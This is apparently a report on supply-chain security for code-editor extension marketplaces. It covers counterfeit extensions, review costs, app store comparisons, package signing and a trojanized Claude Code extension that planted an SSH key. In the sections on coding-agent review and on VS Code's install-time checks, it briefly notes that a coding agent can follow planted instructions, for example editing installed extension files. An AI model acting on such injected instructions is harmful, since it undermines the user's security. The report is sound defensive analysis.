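Pluto Security (2026) found 58 suspicious versions that appeared between June 26 and June 30. The attackers had copied working extensions, many with names linked to AI tools such as Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Cline. In 43 versions, they had added a small block of code that gave the computer a permanent identifier and reported to their server. The other 15 contained no such code when Pluto checked.

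Pluto found that the publishing accounts it examined on GitHub were new and had no public projects. Open VSX's own pages warned users that some of the accounts were not verified owners of the names they were using. The registry could have held the packages for review on that basis instead of only warning users.

A similar incident occurred a month later. *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) describes 77 counterfeit extensions that the company Manifold Security traced to a single internet domain. They appeared between July 26 and August 1 under names belonging to organisations such as AMD, LEGO Education and Salesforce. Most sent the attackers little more than the computer's name, but 19 also collected the username, details of the open project and identifiers from automated build systems, which could reveal the names of private repositories. None of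 the 77 did anything useful for the user. Open VSX removed them on August 3, eight days after the first one appeared.

The listings for the 19 extensions described most of this data collection under the heading "Telemetry". Manifold checked the descriptions against the code and found one false statement. According to the listings, the extensions did not send the values of build-system settings, but the extensions did send them.

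An ordinary check for lookalike names may miss an exact copy, because the real extension may exist only on Microsoft's marketplace. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* reports that Pluto had identified 150 names on Open VSX that could lead developers to packages from unrelated accounts when they moved from VS Code to another editor. Manifold argues that the danger is growing because agents and setup scripts increasingly install extensions by name, in which case nobody reads the warning on the page.

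#### How much the misses reveal

In November 2025 a user called "suspublisher18" uploaded an extension to Microsoft's marketplace with a description stating that it would zip, upload and encrypt files when it first ran. Anyone who had read the description would have stopped it, but it reached the public, and Microsoft removed it by the next day. The extension targeted only a test folder and may have been an experiment.

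Security companies publicise malicious extensions that marketplaces miss, but blocked uploads rarely make the news. Published misses are therefore not enough to calculate a failure rate, and Open VSX may have blocked many other counterfeits. They do show that the problem continues. Boychenko (2026), in *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders*, reported two more malicious extensions in October, both disguised as colour themes, with thousands of installs across the two marketplaces.

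Review also does not cover packages that bypass it. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that on October 29, 2026, an attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly on the cache that serves Cursor's marketplace. Checks on uploads would not have detected these copies.

### False alarms

Stricter scanning can make publishing harder for honest developers. One first-time publisher made a small open-source extension that covers passwords with asterisks on the screen. By the publisher's account, it made no network requests and did not read or write files on disk. Every upload failed with a message about "suspicious content" that did not identify the problem. The publisher suspected that the scanner had reacted to words such as "secrets" and "masking", but could only guess at what to change.

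When malicious packages are rare, even an accurate scanner can flag mostly honest ones. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 packages, 20 of them malicious, and its scanner catches 95% of the malicious packages and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 19 malicious packages and about 100 honest ones, so about five of every six flagged packages would be honest. Microsoft's ratio of 110 removals to 136 reviews is much better, which suggests that its engineers look at a package only when there is strong evidence against it. That protects honest authors but probably lets more malicious extensions through.

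Precautionary removals also hurt honest authors. After the 2025 flaw in its publishing system, Open VSX deactivated 81 versions of 65 extensions. These versions had looked suspicious because their authors had never officially released them, but Loungou reports that their publication dates matched the dates of source code changes, which suggested a false alarm.

When attackers impersonate a publisher, the publisher can lose the use of its own name. After one malware campaign, Open VSX added the extension names that the attackers had used to its list of malicious extensions. In August 2026 it removed three names from the list so that the real publishers could claim them, according to *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign* (Gooding, 2026).

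Marketplaces have a reason to keep some detection rules secret, since attackers would read them too. They can still tell a blocked author which file caused the problem and what kind of problem it was. The author should also get an answer from a person within a fixed time. Microsoft's support team usually answers users' malware reports within one business day, which would also be a reasonable target for authors' appeals.

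### Why coding agents are harder to review

Starting programs and contacting servers would expose a malicious colour theme, but both are normal for a coding agent. Reading secrets can also be normal, because an agent needs the user's key for an AI service and may read a file of passwords to start the project it is working on.

In January 2026, Koi found that two AI assistants on the Visual Studio Marketplace, with about 1.5 million installs between them, were copying every file the user opened and every change to the code to servers in China. Both presented themselves as versions of ChatGPT and worked properly. Legitimate assistants also send code to remote servers, so a reviewer who saw source code leaving the machine during a test run would also have had to notice that these two sent files the user had not asked about.

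Test runs also reveal less about agents than about other extensions. Many agents do little until a user logs in and gives them a task, so a marketplace that installs one and waits may record only a login screen. A fuller test would require an account with the AI provider and a set of realistic tasks. Even then, the model might run different commands the next time, or follow instructions planted after the review.

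Reviewers can still find useful evidence in an agent's behavior. The fake Moltbot assistant contacted an unfamiliar server and downloaded programs as soon as the editor started, before the user had asked for anything. Cohen describes an extension called codegpt-helper that sent the user's key for an AI service to a Discord channel. A legitimate agent needs to send a key only to the service that accepts it. Reviewers should check what an agent does without a request, where it sends data, and whether its listing accurately describes both.

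Part of that comparison can be automated. JavaSith uses a language model to check the extension's code and privacy policy for contradictions with its behaviour in the test run. A similar check might have found the false statement about build-system settings in the counterfeit listings. It would not have helped against an attacker who described everything truthfully, since few users read such descriptions.

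### Extra checks and their cost

Checking ownership of names across marketplaces seems to offer the most protection for the effort. When an account uploads an extension to Open VSX under a name that already exists on Microsoft's marketplace, Open VSX could hold it until the uploader proves a connection to the original publisher. A link from the original project's website or code repository would be enough. This rule would probably have stopped most of the June and July counterfeits. It would not have stopped the fake Moltbot assistant, which copied a product with no extension on either marketplace. The rule would also slow down volunteers who republish other people's free extensions in good faith, and somebody would have to handle their requests.

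A marketplace could cover some of that gap by giving several outside security companies access to a new publisher's first AI assistant for a day before listing it. Aikido detected the fake on its first day, which suggests that a day could be enough. The hold would delay an honest newcomer's first release by only a day.

Marketplaces could also look for code in extensions that are unlikely to need it. A colour theme, for example, is mostly a list of colours and rarely needs to run anything, so a person should review any theme that contains a program. Microsoft already warns authors that hard-to-read code in themes and icons attracts suspicion.

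Readable source code would help reviewers with more complicated extensions. Developers usually compress their code into one large file with shortened names before publishing, which makes it load faster but very hard to read. Mozilla asks developers of Firefox add-ons to supply the original source when they submit compressed code. Google accepts compressed code in Chrome extensions but forbids deliberately disguised code. Extension marketplaces for editors could adopt Mozilla's rule for any extension that runs commands. Companies could give reviewers private code in confidence.

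Source code is much more useful if the marketplace can confirm that it produced the package. A reproducible build allows this, because anyone who builds from the same source gets an identical file. The marketplace would rebuild the extension on its own clean machine and compare the result with the submitted package. In one of the June counterfeits, Pluto found that the added code was missing from the source map, a file that links the packaged code to the original. A rebuild from the genuine project's source would have exposed it. It would probably also have exposed an attack like the one on TanStack, where the malicious code came from a poisoned cache and not from the project's source.

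Rebuilding cannot reveal malicious code that a dishonest publisher has put in the source. It also takes work, because build tools often insert dates or file paths that change the result, and an author may have to rebuild for each of several platforms. Marketplaces should therefore start with popular coding agents, whose publishers can most easily do this work.

Having people review changes to code that runs commands would be the most expensive check, but a rough calculation suggests that a limited version is affordable. If each of the ten most popular AI extensions, which account for most installs, published a new version every day and a reviewer spent an hour on each one, the reviews would take about 3,650 hours a year, or the work of about two full-time people. A monthly review of all 1,085 AI extensions that Lyu and colleagues counted in 2024 would take about 13,000 hours a year, or the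 work of seven to eight people. There are probably more extensions now.

An hour of review would be enough only if the reviewer could see readable source and a list of changes since the last version. Tired reviewers are more likely to approve a harmful release, especially when almost every release is harmless. Reviews would also delay urgent security fixes, so the marketplace would need a faster route for them, which attackers would try to use. A reasonable compromise is to approve a fix quickly if it only changes existing code, and delay any release that adds a new way to run commands, a new server or a new program to download.

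## What mobile app stores show about review

Apple and Google review far more software than any extension marketplace does, and Apple has a person look at every app. Their experience helps show what human review adds to scanning and what it costs. It is hard to tell whether review works, though, because the annual totals both companies publish leave out the number most needed to judge that.

### How Apple and Google check apps

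Much of the public detail about Apple's review process comes from a competition lawsuit in which Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, challenged Apple's rule that iPhone apps must come through its App Store. The ruling in *Epic v. Apple* (2021) describes how review worked at the time.

Apple charged developers $99 and required a name, address, telephone number, payment card and sometimes a government photo ID. Its contract forbade developers to hide features from reviewers and required them to resubmit their apps for every update, including bug fixes. It also barred most apps from downloading executable code. An app could download interpreted code, which another program reads and runs, but only if that code did not change the app's main purpose or bypass the phone's security features.

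Automated tools scanned each submission, and then a reviewer checked that the app matched its description and that the access it requested made sense for its purpose. A tic-tac-toe game that requested access to the camera or health data might fail. An Apple manager testified that his reviewers had found new kinds of threat that the automated tools missed. Apple has since added more automation. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) describes AI tools that compare apps with one another and flag worrying changes in updates, so that reviewers can concentrate on those.

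Apple promised developers that it would finish half of its reviews within 24 hours and 90% within 48, and claimed at trial that it was finishing 96% within 24 hours. The head of the app company Down Dog testified that this figure was skewed, but nobody at the trial pursued the point. PC Gamer's *Apple employs 500 people to check every single App Store submission manually*, which cites figures for 2020, reports that Apple rejected about 40% of submitted apps.

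If 500 reviewers each worked 1,800 hours a year, they would have roughly six minutes for each of the 9.1 million submissions that Apple evaluated in 2025. The staffing figure is several years old, and Apple may have hired more people since. Six minutes is enough to open a calculator app and notice that it requests camera access, which is PC Gamer's example of something a machine might overlook, but it is far too short to read the code. At an hour per submission, the time suggested earlier for popular AI extensions, Apple would need about 5,000 reviewers.

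Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes on Google Play and rechecks apps after publication. Generative AI models help its human reviewers find complicated malicious patterns faster. Google's report for 2025 does not give the number of reviewers or the time they spend on each app. It does describe automated checks that developers get before they submit an app, which catch common reasons for rejection such as misused permissions or a broken privacy policy link. Extension marketplaces could copy this service. It could have helped the developer of the password-masking extension, who could only guess why Microsoft's scanner kept refusing it.

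### Why rejection counts prove little

In 2025 Apple rejected over 2 million submissions, including nearly 800,000 updates. It also closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns and refused more than 138,000 applications to become a developer. Google blocked over 1.75 million apps and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts.

These figures count only what the companies caught. Judging the quality of review also requires knowing how many harmful apps got through, and a store that blocks a thousand malicious apps might have missed ten or ten thousand. Both sides in *Epic v. Apple* cited rejection rates, but the judge did not accept them as evidence of the error rate, since reviewers can approve or reject an app for good or bad reasons.

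Many rejections also have little to do with malware. Apple's total includes submissions with bugs, over 443,000 with privacy violations, and over 371,000 that were spam, copied other apps or misled users.

The trend over time is also hard to interpret. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* reports that Google Play blocked 2.28 million apps in 2023 and 2.36 million in 2024. Google attributes the lower 2025 figure to defences that discourage bad actors from trying. That may be right, but if the number had risen, Google could have said that it was catching more. The fall could also mean that attackers got better at passing the checks, or that the new checks before submission now stop some bad apps before Google counts them.

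The only error rate from the trial came from Apple's former head of app review, who put it at around 15% in 2015. The judge considered that relatively small. The ruling does not specify whether the errors were bad apps approved, good apps refused, or both. If the same rate applied to the 2025 submissions, Apple would have made nearly 1.4 million wrong decisions. A senior Apple executive also admitted that the company had tools for collecting malware data on Macs but not on iPhones, so the judge gave little weight to his claim that iPhones had less malware.

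Apple reported that in 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review and later changed what they did. This is a partial count of the apps its review missed.

Lists of failures don't show how many others review prevented. Epic pointed to scams and offensive apps that had appeared in the App Store, but the judge was not persuaded because Epic had not shown how many more there would have been without review. The same caution applies to the counterfeit extensions on Open VSX.

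### Where unwanted Android apps come from

Researchers can avoid this problem by looking at users' phones instead of the stores' records. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) used data from 12 million Android devices whose owners ran a large security company's antivirus software and had agreed to share data. The records, from June to September 2019, listed the apps on each phone and, in most cases, the program that installed each one.

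The researchers looked up 4.6 million app files in VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus engines. They called an app unwanted if at least four engines flagged it. This category includes malware and lesser nuisances such as abusive advertising software. By that definition, 18.3% of the phones had at least one unwanted app during the four months. Stricter and looser definitions gave results between 10% and 24%.

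They then traced 412.6 million installations to their sources. The table gives the main ones.

| Source of the app | Share of all installations | Share of unwanted installations | Share of the source's app files that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Backups and transfers from an old phone | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Package installers, mostly for files opened by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
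| Software preinstalled by phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Google Play was one of the safest sources of apps, but it delivered two-thirds of the unwanted installations because most apps came from it. Visual Studio Marketplace might likewise deliver most of the harmful extensions that developers install, even if its checks were the best available.

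The researchers conclude that other app stores were about five times riskier than Google Play. That comparison counts app files, so a file on a million phones has the same weight as a file on one. Comparing each source's share of unwanted installations with its share of all installations gives a smaller gap of about 2.4 times. The stores also differed greatly, so a second marketplace is not necessarily dangerous. Amazon's store had a rate of 0.7%, almost as low as Google's, while Huawei's had 11.7%.

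The study's sample came from one company's customers and over-represented North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers had VirusTotal results for only 13% of the app files and treated the rest as harmless, so the true share of affected phones was probably higher. Malware that both Google and the antivirus engines missed would not be counted at all. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of review from other differences, since people who install apps from a browser may be looking for riskier things, such as pirated games. Kotzias and colleagues interpret the low rate as a sign that Google's defences work, which is the most likely explanation, though their data can't prove it.

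Google's newer figures show a much larger gap than the one of about six times between browsers and Google Play in 2019. In *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Frey (2025) reported over 50 times more malware from apps downloaded from the internet than from apps on Google Play. By March 2026 Google's figure was 90 times, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers. Some of the difference from 2019 may be because Google counted malware, while the earlier study also counted nuisance software. Frey's announcement does not explain how Google did the count, and Google has an interest in showing that its store is safer.

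### A test of identity checks without review

Google cited the 50-fold figure to justify a new rule under which Android developers must prove who they are, even if they never use Google Play. Frey, a Google vice-president, compares the rule to the ID check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags. Google will confirm the developer's identity without reviewing the app. Google argues that anonymous criminals can otherwise return with a new app as soon as it takes the last one down.

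To register, a developer gives Google a legal name, address and contact details, and may have to upload a government ID, according to The Hacker News (2026). A full account has a one-time fee of $25. The developer must also prove ownership of each app by submitting a copy signed with the app's private key.

The first stage of Android's developer verification rule began on September 30, 2026 (Forsythe, 2026, *Android developer verification*). Since then, phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand that come with Google's services have checked apps from seven stores, including Google Play and those of Samsung and Xiaomi. The rule will apply worldwide in January 2027, according to *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026).

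There are two main ways around the full requirement. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without an ID or a fee. Users can also install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow. The user changes a setting meant for developers, confirms their identity, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours, and can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The delay is meant to interrupt scammers who pressure victims into installing something immediately. Developers who install apps with Android's command-line tool do not have to wait.

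#### Objections from open-source developers

F-Droid, a non-profit project that distributes free, open-source Android apps, said the rule would end the project. It builds and signs apps by many contributors, some of whom use pseudonyms and won't give Google their legal identity. F-Droid cannot force them to register, and it won't register the apps in its own name because that would in effect take exclusive distribution rights away from the authors.

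EFF, an American digital rights organisation, asks why Google needs to see a driving licence to judge whether an app is safe, and objects to a database of nearly every Android developer. NewPipe, a popular open-source app for watching YouTube, has refused to comply with the ID checks and is telling its users how to get around the restrictions (Mehta, 2026, *NewPipe, other open-source apps are preparing users for Google's sideloading crackdown*). More than 70 organisations in 23 countries back a campaign asking Google to drop the ID checks for apps outside its store.

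Google replies that developers can still distribute apps directly or through any store, and that the identity checks it began on Google Play in 2023 have helped stop fraud and malware. It presents the hobbyist accounts and the advanced flow as ways to preserve that choice. The Hacker News observes that these concessions address the complaint that Google was ending independent installation, but still leave one company to decide whose apps are easy to install. It is also unclear how developers can appeal if Google flags them by mistake, and how long Google will keep the identity records.

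#### What the test can show so far

EFF is right that a developer's identity reveals nothing about the code, but Google makes the narrower claim that the rule will slow down people who keep coming back under new names, which is plausible. The evidence from Google Play is mixed. Google banned 333,000 developer accounts in 2023, 158,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025, which could mean that fewer repeat offenders were getting in. But the number of blocked apps rose slightly in 2024, which is hard to explain if there were far fewer bad actors.

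The staged launch could provide better evidence if Google compared malware rates in the four countries with rates in similar countries where the rule did not yet apply. The comparison would be imperfect because Google chose those four for their severe problems with scams, and rates often fall after a bad year even without a new rule. The first stage also focuses on app stores, while Google's argument for the rule is based on malware from outside them. The worldwide expansion in January will leave little time for the comparison.

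An identity check on extension marketplaces would mainly hinder people who publish counterfeits from new accounts, as attackers did on Open VSX in June, because they would need a real, stolen or borrowed identity for each new batch. It would not have stopped the takeovers of Nx Console or Cyberhaven's extension.

The 20-device account is a better idea to copy. An unverified author could share an extension with a small group of testers and would have to prove their identity only before offering it to everyone. This would spare most hobbyists the paperwork and keep anonymous attackers from reaching many users.

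### What carries over to coding agents

Phones and editors differ most in what happens after a bad app gets through. The judge in *Epic v. Apple* listed four protections against malware on the iPhone: scanning for known malware, certificates that link code to a developer, a sandbox that confines each app, and App Store review, the only one that depends on the store. Epic's security expert argued that the phone's own protections mattered most and that review was a secondary check. The judge agreed that review was imperfect but found that it still mattered because people often grant access by mistake, for example to a fake dating app that asks for their photos and then holds the photos to ransom.

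A phone app that deceives a reviewer still needs the user's permission to access photos or contacts, while a VS Code extension has the user's own permissions as soon as it runs. Extension review therefore has to prevent harm that a phone's operating system would block or limit, yet human reviewers read far fewer submissions for the editor marketplaces than for Apple.

Copying Apple's method directly would not be enough. Apple's reviewers compare the permissions an app requests with its stated purpose, but a VS Code extension does not have to request any. Even if the manifest had to list permissions, the comparison would reveal little about a coding agent, because its purpose could justify almost any of them.

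Apple's restriction on downloaded code also needs adjusting for coding agents, which have to write and run new code. Marketplaces could still apply the rule to the extension itself and refuse any extension that fetches undeclared programs. That would have covered the fake Moltbot assistant without affecting the commands an agent runs for its user. Apple's contract had a similar exception for apps that teach programming, which could download and run code if the user could see and edit all of it.

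Apple's approach to Mac software may be the easiest to adapt. Developers can distribute Mac apps themselves, but Apple first scans the apps with automated tools and marks those that pass, a process called notarization. An app without the mark opens with a warning. The judge concluded that Apple could add a fuller review, including human checks, to this process, because developers can distribute an app anywhere once Apple has reviewed it.

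Microsoft and Open VSX could also accept each other's reviews of the extensions they both carry, and use the time saved to look more closely at popular coding agents. But a mistake in a shared review would affect every marketplace that relied on it. Reviews do make mistakes, and 110 instances of malware got past notarization on the Mac in 2020. The two sides' experts disagreed about whether several separate reviewers catch more than a single central one. The judge found both arguments plausible but had no evidence of which effect was larger. A sensible start would be to share the slow human review of major agents and let each marketplace keep its own automated scans.

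## Signing and checking packages

Review protects developers only if the package they receive is the one the marketplace checked. After review, a package may be stored on servers, in a download cache, or in a mirror run by another company, and anyone who can write to one of these can replace it. In October 2026 an attacker did this to the Claude Code extension. An editor can detect the replacement by checking a digital signature.

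### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter of Word Count's code would give a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash, and guessing would take about 2^256 attempts.

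Before Microsoft's marketplace signed extensions, Salesforce published a list of hashes for its own extensions. Users could download an extension, calculate its hash and compare it with the list. This check works only if an attacker cannot also edit the list.

A digital signature avoids the need for a list. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. In RSA, a widely used method, the public key is two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. To sign a package with hash h, the signer calculates s = h^d mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone can check the signature by calculating s^e mod n, which should equal h.

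Suppose n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and Word Count's hash is 5. The signature is 5^7 mod 33, which is 14. The editor calculates 14^3 mod 33, gets 5, and compares that with the hash of the file it downloaded. If someone has altered the file and its hash is now 6, the numbers differ and the editor should refuse the file. The attacker would need d to make a new signature. Anyone can work out d here because 33 is 3 × 11, but real values of n have more than 600 digits, and nobody has a practical way to factor them.

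The editor also needs the genuine public key. If it fetches the key from the same server as the package, an attacker who controls that server can replace both, so the key should come built into the editor.

### Who accepted the package and who built it

A marketplace signature shows that the marketplace accepted that exact file. It doesn't show who built the file, because the marketplace signs whatever arrives with a valid credential. A publisher signature shows that someone holding the author's private key approved the file, and the marketplace cannot forge it. But an author can sign malware that nobody has reviewed, so the two signatures work best together.

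MongoDB, the database company, signs its VS Code extension itself. To check the signature, a user downloads the signature file from GitHub, imports MongoDB's public key from its website and runs a command in a terminal. Few people are likely to repeat this for every automatic update. To protect most users, the editor would have to check the signature itself.

In June 2025 Microsoft listed publisher signing as possible future work. It would require signatures on all Microsoft-owned extensions and give other publishers the tools to sign theirs.

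### How VS Code checks a package

VS Code checks the marketplace's signature when it installs an extension. Berkowitz reports in *VS Code 1.100* that this version, from spring 2025, made the check mandatory on every platform except 32-bit ARM Linux.

Some users can still skip signature verification. In *Vscode oss can't verify extensions*, a user of an open-source build of VS Code reports that verification failed with an "UnknownError" when they installed the Python extension. The user could cancel, report the problem, read more, or choose "Install Anyway", which installed the extension without a check. *Code cannot verify the extension signature*, a bug report for Arch Linux, describes the same error with both Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX. The fault was probably in the builds, since nothing suggests that the packages were bad. People learn to ignore a warning that appears for genuine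 packages.

Users can also install an extension file by hand. In the forum thread *Can't install VSCode Modern Fortran*, a user was advised to do this after their editor rejected an extension that the marketplace had not signed. This is riskier than it looks, because researchers found a way to make a malicious file appear to come from a verified publisher. Microsoft replied that the behaviour was by design and that signature verification would keep such a file off its marketplace, according to The Hacker News (2025). That check does not protect someone who gets the file from a website or a colleague.

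Microsoft's security documentation describes checking packages only at installation. The unpacked files then stay in the user's home directory, where other programs, including a coding agent that follows planted instructions, can edit them. After installing an extension from its store, Chrome can compare the extension's files with signed hashes and disable the extension if they have changed.

### How the marketplaces differ

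| Marketplace | Marketplace signature | Publisher signature | Check on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Marketplace | Every VS Code extension | A future plan in June 2025 | VS Code checks at installation by default |
| Open VSX | Yes | Not part of the standard check | Each editor decides; Cursor offers it as an enterprise setting |
| JetBrains Marketplace | Yes | Yes | The editor warns the user about a missing or revoked author signature |
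| Chrome Web Store | Yes | Optional, for uploads | Chrome normally refuses packages that the store has not signed |
| Firefox Add-ons | Yes | No | Standard versions of Firefox refuse unsigned add-ons |

JetBrains comes closest to covering both the author and the marketplace. The author signs the plugin, and JetBrains adds its own signature when it accepts the upload. But if there is a problem with the author's signature, the user gets a warning that they can dismiss.

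Google offers an optional scheme called verified uploads, in which a developer registers a public key with the Chrome Web Store. The store then rejects any upload that isn't signed with the matching private key. Google then signs each accepted package for delivery. The Cyberhaven attackers had permission to upload, but with this protection they would also have needed the private key.

Mozilla's rule is the strictest for users. Add-ons need Mozilla's signature even if their authors distribute them from their own websites, and only special versions of Firefox, such as those for developers and large organisations, let users turn the requirement off. Mozilla can therefore block a malicious add-on wherever people download it, but it also has some control over software it does not distribute.

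### The altered Claude Code extension

The attack on Cursor began at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Fireworks found unauthorised use of its internal credentials on October 6, 2026. Uber and Notion also traced breaches of their data to Fireworks.

Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to storage containing records of coding agent sessions, mostly from 2025. Cursor was permitted to train models on these records. The key was read-only, so an attacker who obtained it could copy the records but not change them. However, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that a small number of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed. Coding agents often handle passwords and keys, and a full record of a session can preserve them.

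The attacker used these credentials to enter some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used, and from there reached archived source code, customer support conversations and credentials that users had sent to the support team. One credential stolen from Cursor's internal data allowed changes to the cache that serves its extension marketplace. Cursor says it had noticed the intrusion and begun replacing credentials before the attack on the marketplace, but it gives no date for this.

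On October 29 the attacker put altered copies of the Claude Code extension directly into the cache. They were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. Those 11 hours covered most of the working day in Europe and the eastern United States. Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users received an altered copy.

The altered extension still worked. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that only one file differed from the normal package. The attacker put 66 lines before the genuine code, so the added lines ran when the extension loaded, even if the user never opened a conversation with Claude. They collected details about the computer, including the names of settings that might hold passwords or keys, and added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for remote login. They also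 tried to switch on remote login and open a connection the attacker could use to log in.

That last part failed on most machines because the code contained errors and the extension lacked administrator rights. But the added key and the programs that kept retrying the connection could remain after a user uninstalled the extension.

#### The mistaken first reports

OpenSourceMalware began its report by saying that the official extension had been compromised and that the malicious version was on Open VSX. It named the Anthropic employee who owned the listing there and asked whether that person's account had been hacked. Later in the report, it acknowledged that the origin of the files was unknown and that they did not prove a compromise of Anthropic's official release. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) checked these early claims against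 the registry's records.

Cursor later confirmed that Open VSX never had the malware. Rojas reports that Microsoft said its marketplace had never carried the altered packages and that Anthropic had confirmed its systems were safe. The confusion is understandable because the copy used Anthropic's name and the extension's real identifier, but comparing it with the signed package on Open VSX would have shown the difference before anyone blamed Anthropic.

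The first list of file hashes was also unreliable. Cursor initially named only version 2.1.313 and gave hashes for its Mac and Windows packages. The next day it added version 2.1.312 and changed the hashes, according to *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese edition of its notice. Neither new hash for 2.1.313 was on the first list, so a company that searched only for the original two would have missed both packages. A signature check doesn't need a list of bad files, because it rejects anything the expected signer has not approved.

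### Which check would have refused it

Cursor's marketplace copies packages from Open VSX, so the outcome depends on whether the check happens before or after the attacker's change.

| Check | Would it have refused the altered copy? |
|---|---|
| Open VSX checks packages at upload | No, because the attacker uploaded nothing to Open VSX |
| Cursor checks Open VSX's signature once, when it copies the package | No, because the attacker changed the cache directly |
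| Cursor's server checks Open VSX's signature before every download | Yes, unless the attacker could also change the checking program |
| Cursor's server adds its own signature at download | No, because it would sign the altered copy |
| The editor checks Open VSX's signature at installation | Yes |
| The editor checks Anthropic's signature at installation | Yes |

The check in the editor is the most dependable, because someone who controls the cache does not control the developer's computer. To forge a signature, the attacker would have needed Open VSX's private key, which Cursor does not hold. For the check to work, the editor would have to treat a missing signature as a failure, since an attacker could delete the signature. It should also refuse to replace an extension with an older version unless the user asks, because an old package with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

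Anthropic's signature would add protection if someone tampered with a package inside Open VSX itself. A mirror can keep both signatures because copying a file does not change its hash. If the mirror modifies an extension or builds its own replacement, as Anysphere does for some popular extensions, it needs to sign the result with a key that nobody can reach through the cache.

Cursor's other controls would have been weaker here. A company can restrict its developers to approved publishers or extension identifiers, but the altered copy had the approved identifier. The verified badge would not have helped either, because it covers only the publisher's identity. In *Extension publisher verified on OpenVSX not showing as such in Cursor*, a SonarSource employee, JBL_Sonar, asked why the company's badge was missing and was told that Cursor verifies publishers itself.

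#### What Cursor has disclosed about its checks

In August 2026, Cursor offered signature verification as a setting that enterprise teams could turn on. In a February thread, *Extensions Fail to Install in Dev Containers*, an apparent Cursor employee called the feature new and thought the company had not yet switched it on.

Since the attack, Cursor has published the attacker's route, the affected versions, the hours of the attack and an upper limit on the number of users affected. It has also confirmed that the attacker did not obtain the keys for signing the editor's own releases. But neither its account of the attack nor its list of completed repairs mentions extension signatures. Cursor also doesn't explain in either document whether the enterprise setting blocked the altered copies, whether other users' editors checked anything, or why its proxy's malware analysis did not stop the copies.

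The most likely explanation is that ordinary users' editors did not require a valid Open VSX signature, but Cursor has not confirmed this. The company checked that every other extension in its marketplace was authentic and rebuilt the marketplace afterwards. That was a sensible repair, but a signature check in the editor would also protect users if someone gets into the cache again.

### Keeping the check switched on

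Mandatory signature checks can block legitimate extensions. In the February thread, a user could not install Python extensions inside a container, an isolated environment for a project. Cursor's editor lacked the component that verifies signatures, and the signature files it downloaded for some extensions were invalid. The editor then removed related extensions that had already installed correctly. The user suggested that the editor install extensions without verification when the check was unavailable, but an attacker could then bypass the check by making it unavailable. Cursor apparently fixed the problem in version 2.5.21, and users confirmed that installation worked again.

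Expired keys and certificates cause similar trouble. Coder makes an extension that downloads a program and checks its signature. When the signing key expired, the check failed for everyone on the affected versions, and Coder told users who could not update that they could disable the check (Coder, 2026). In May 2019, an expired Mozilla certificate disabled add-ons, including security tools, for most Firefox users.

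These failures show why marketplaces should manage keys carefully, but they do not justify making signatures optional. Marketplaces should replace keys well before they expire, include the next public key in editor updates ahead of time, and test installations on every supported system. Editors should also show clearer errors than "UnknownError". If a component is missing, the editor needs an update. If a hash does not match, the editor should block installation with no button to continue, at least for coding agents.

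Authors and testers still need to run unsigned extensions. They could use a separate developer mode, as Firefox's special versions allow, instead of a button shown to every user.

### Build provenance and public logs

A publisher signature shows that someone with the publisher's key approved a package, but not which source code went into it. Build provenance records this in a statement, signed by the build service, that contains the package's hash, the code repository, the exact source version and the workflow that ran. An editor or marketplace can then check that the package matches the statement and that the repository is the expected one.

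Provenance would have exposed the altered Claude Code extension, because its hash would not have matched any statement from Anthropic's build system. It can also expose a package that someone uploads with a stolen token and without a build. This works only if the marketplace requires provenance for the extension, or rejects a release without it when earlier releases had it. Microsoft's 2025 account of its protections and plans does not mention provenance. npm lets authors attach provenance statements, which go into a public log run by the Sigstore project.

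A public log makes it hard to change the record of releases without anyone noticing. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes those results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that Word Count 0.1.1 is in a log of about a million entries, the operator needs to supply only 20 neighbouring hashes, because 2^20 is just over a million. The user's software combines them with the entry's hash and checks that the result matches the root. Changing an old entry changes the root, so anyone who has kept an earlier root can detect it. Outsiders must also compare the roots they receive, or a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people.

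Open VSX 1.1.0 includes a preview of a public, append-only record of every visible change to an extension version, including publication, deactivation and removal. The Eclipse Foundation intends the record for monitoring tools and mirrors. An ordinary deletion makes the version unavailable but keeps its database entry, so the history stays complete.

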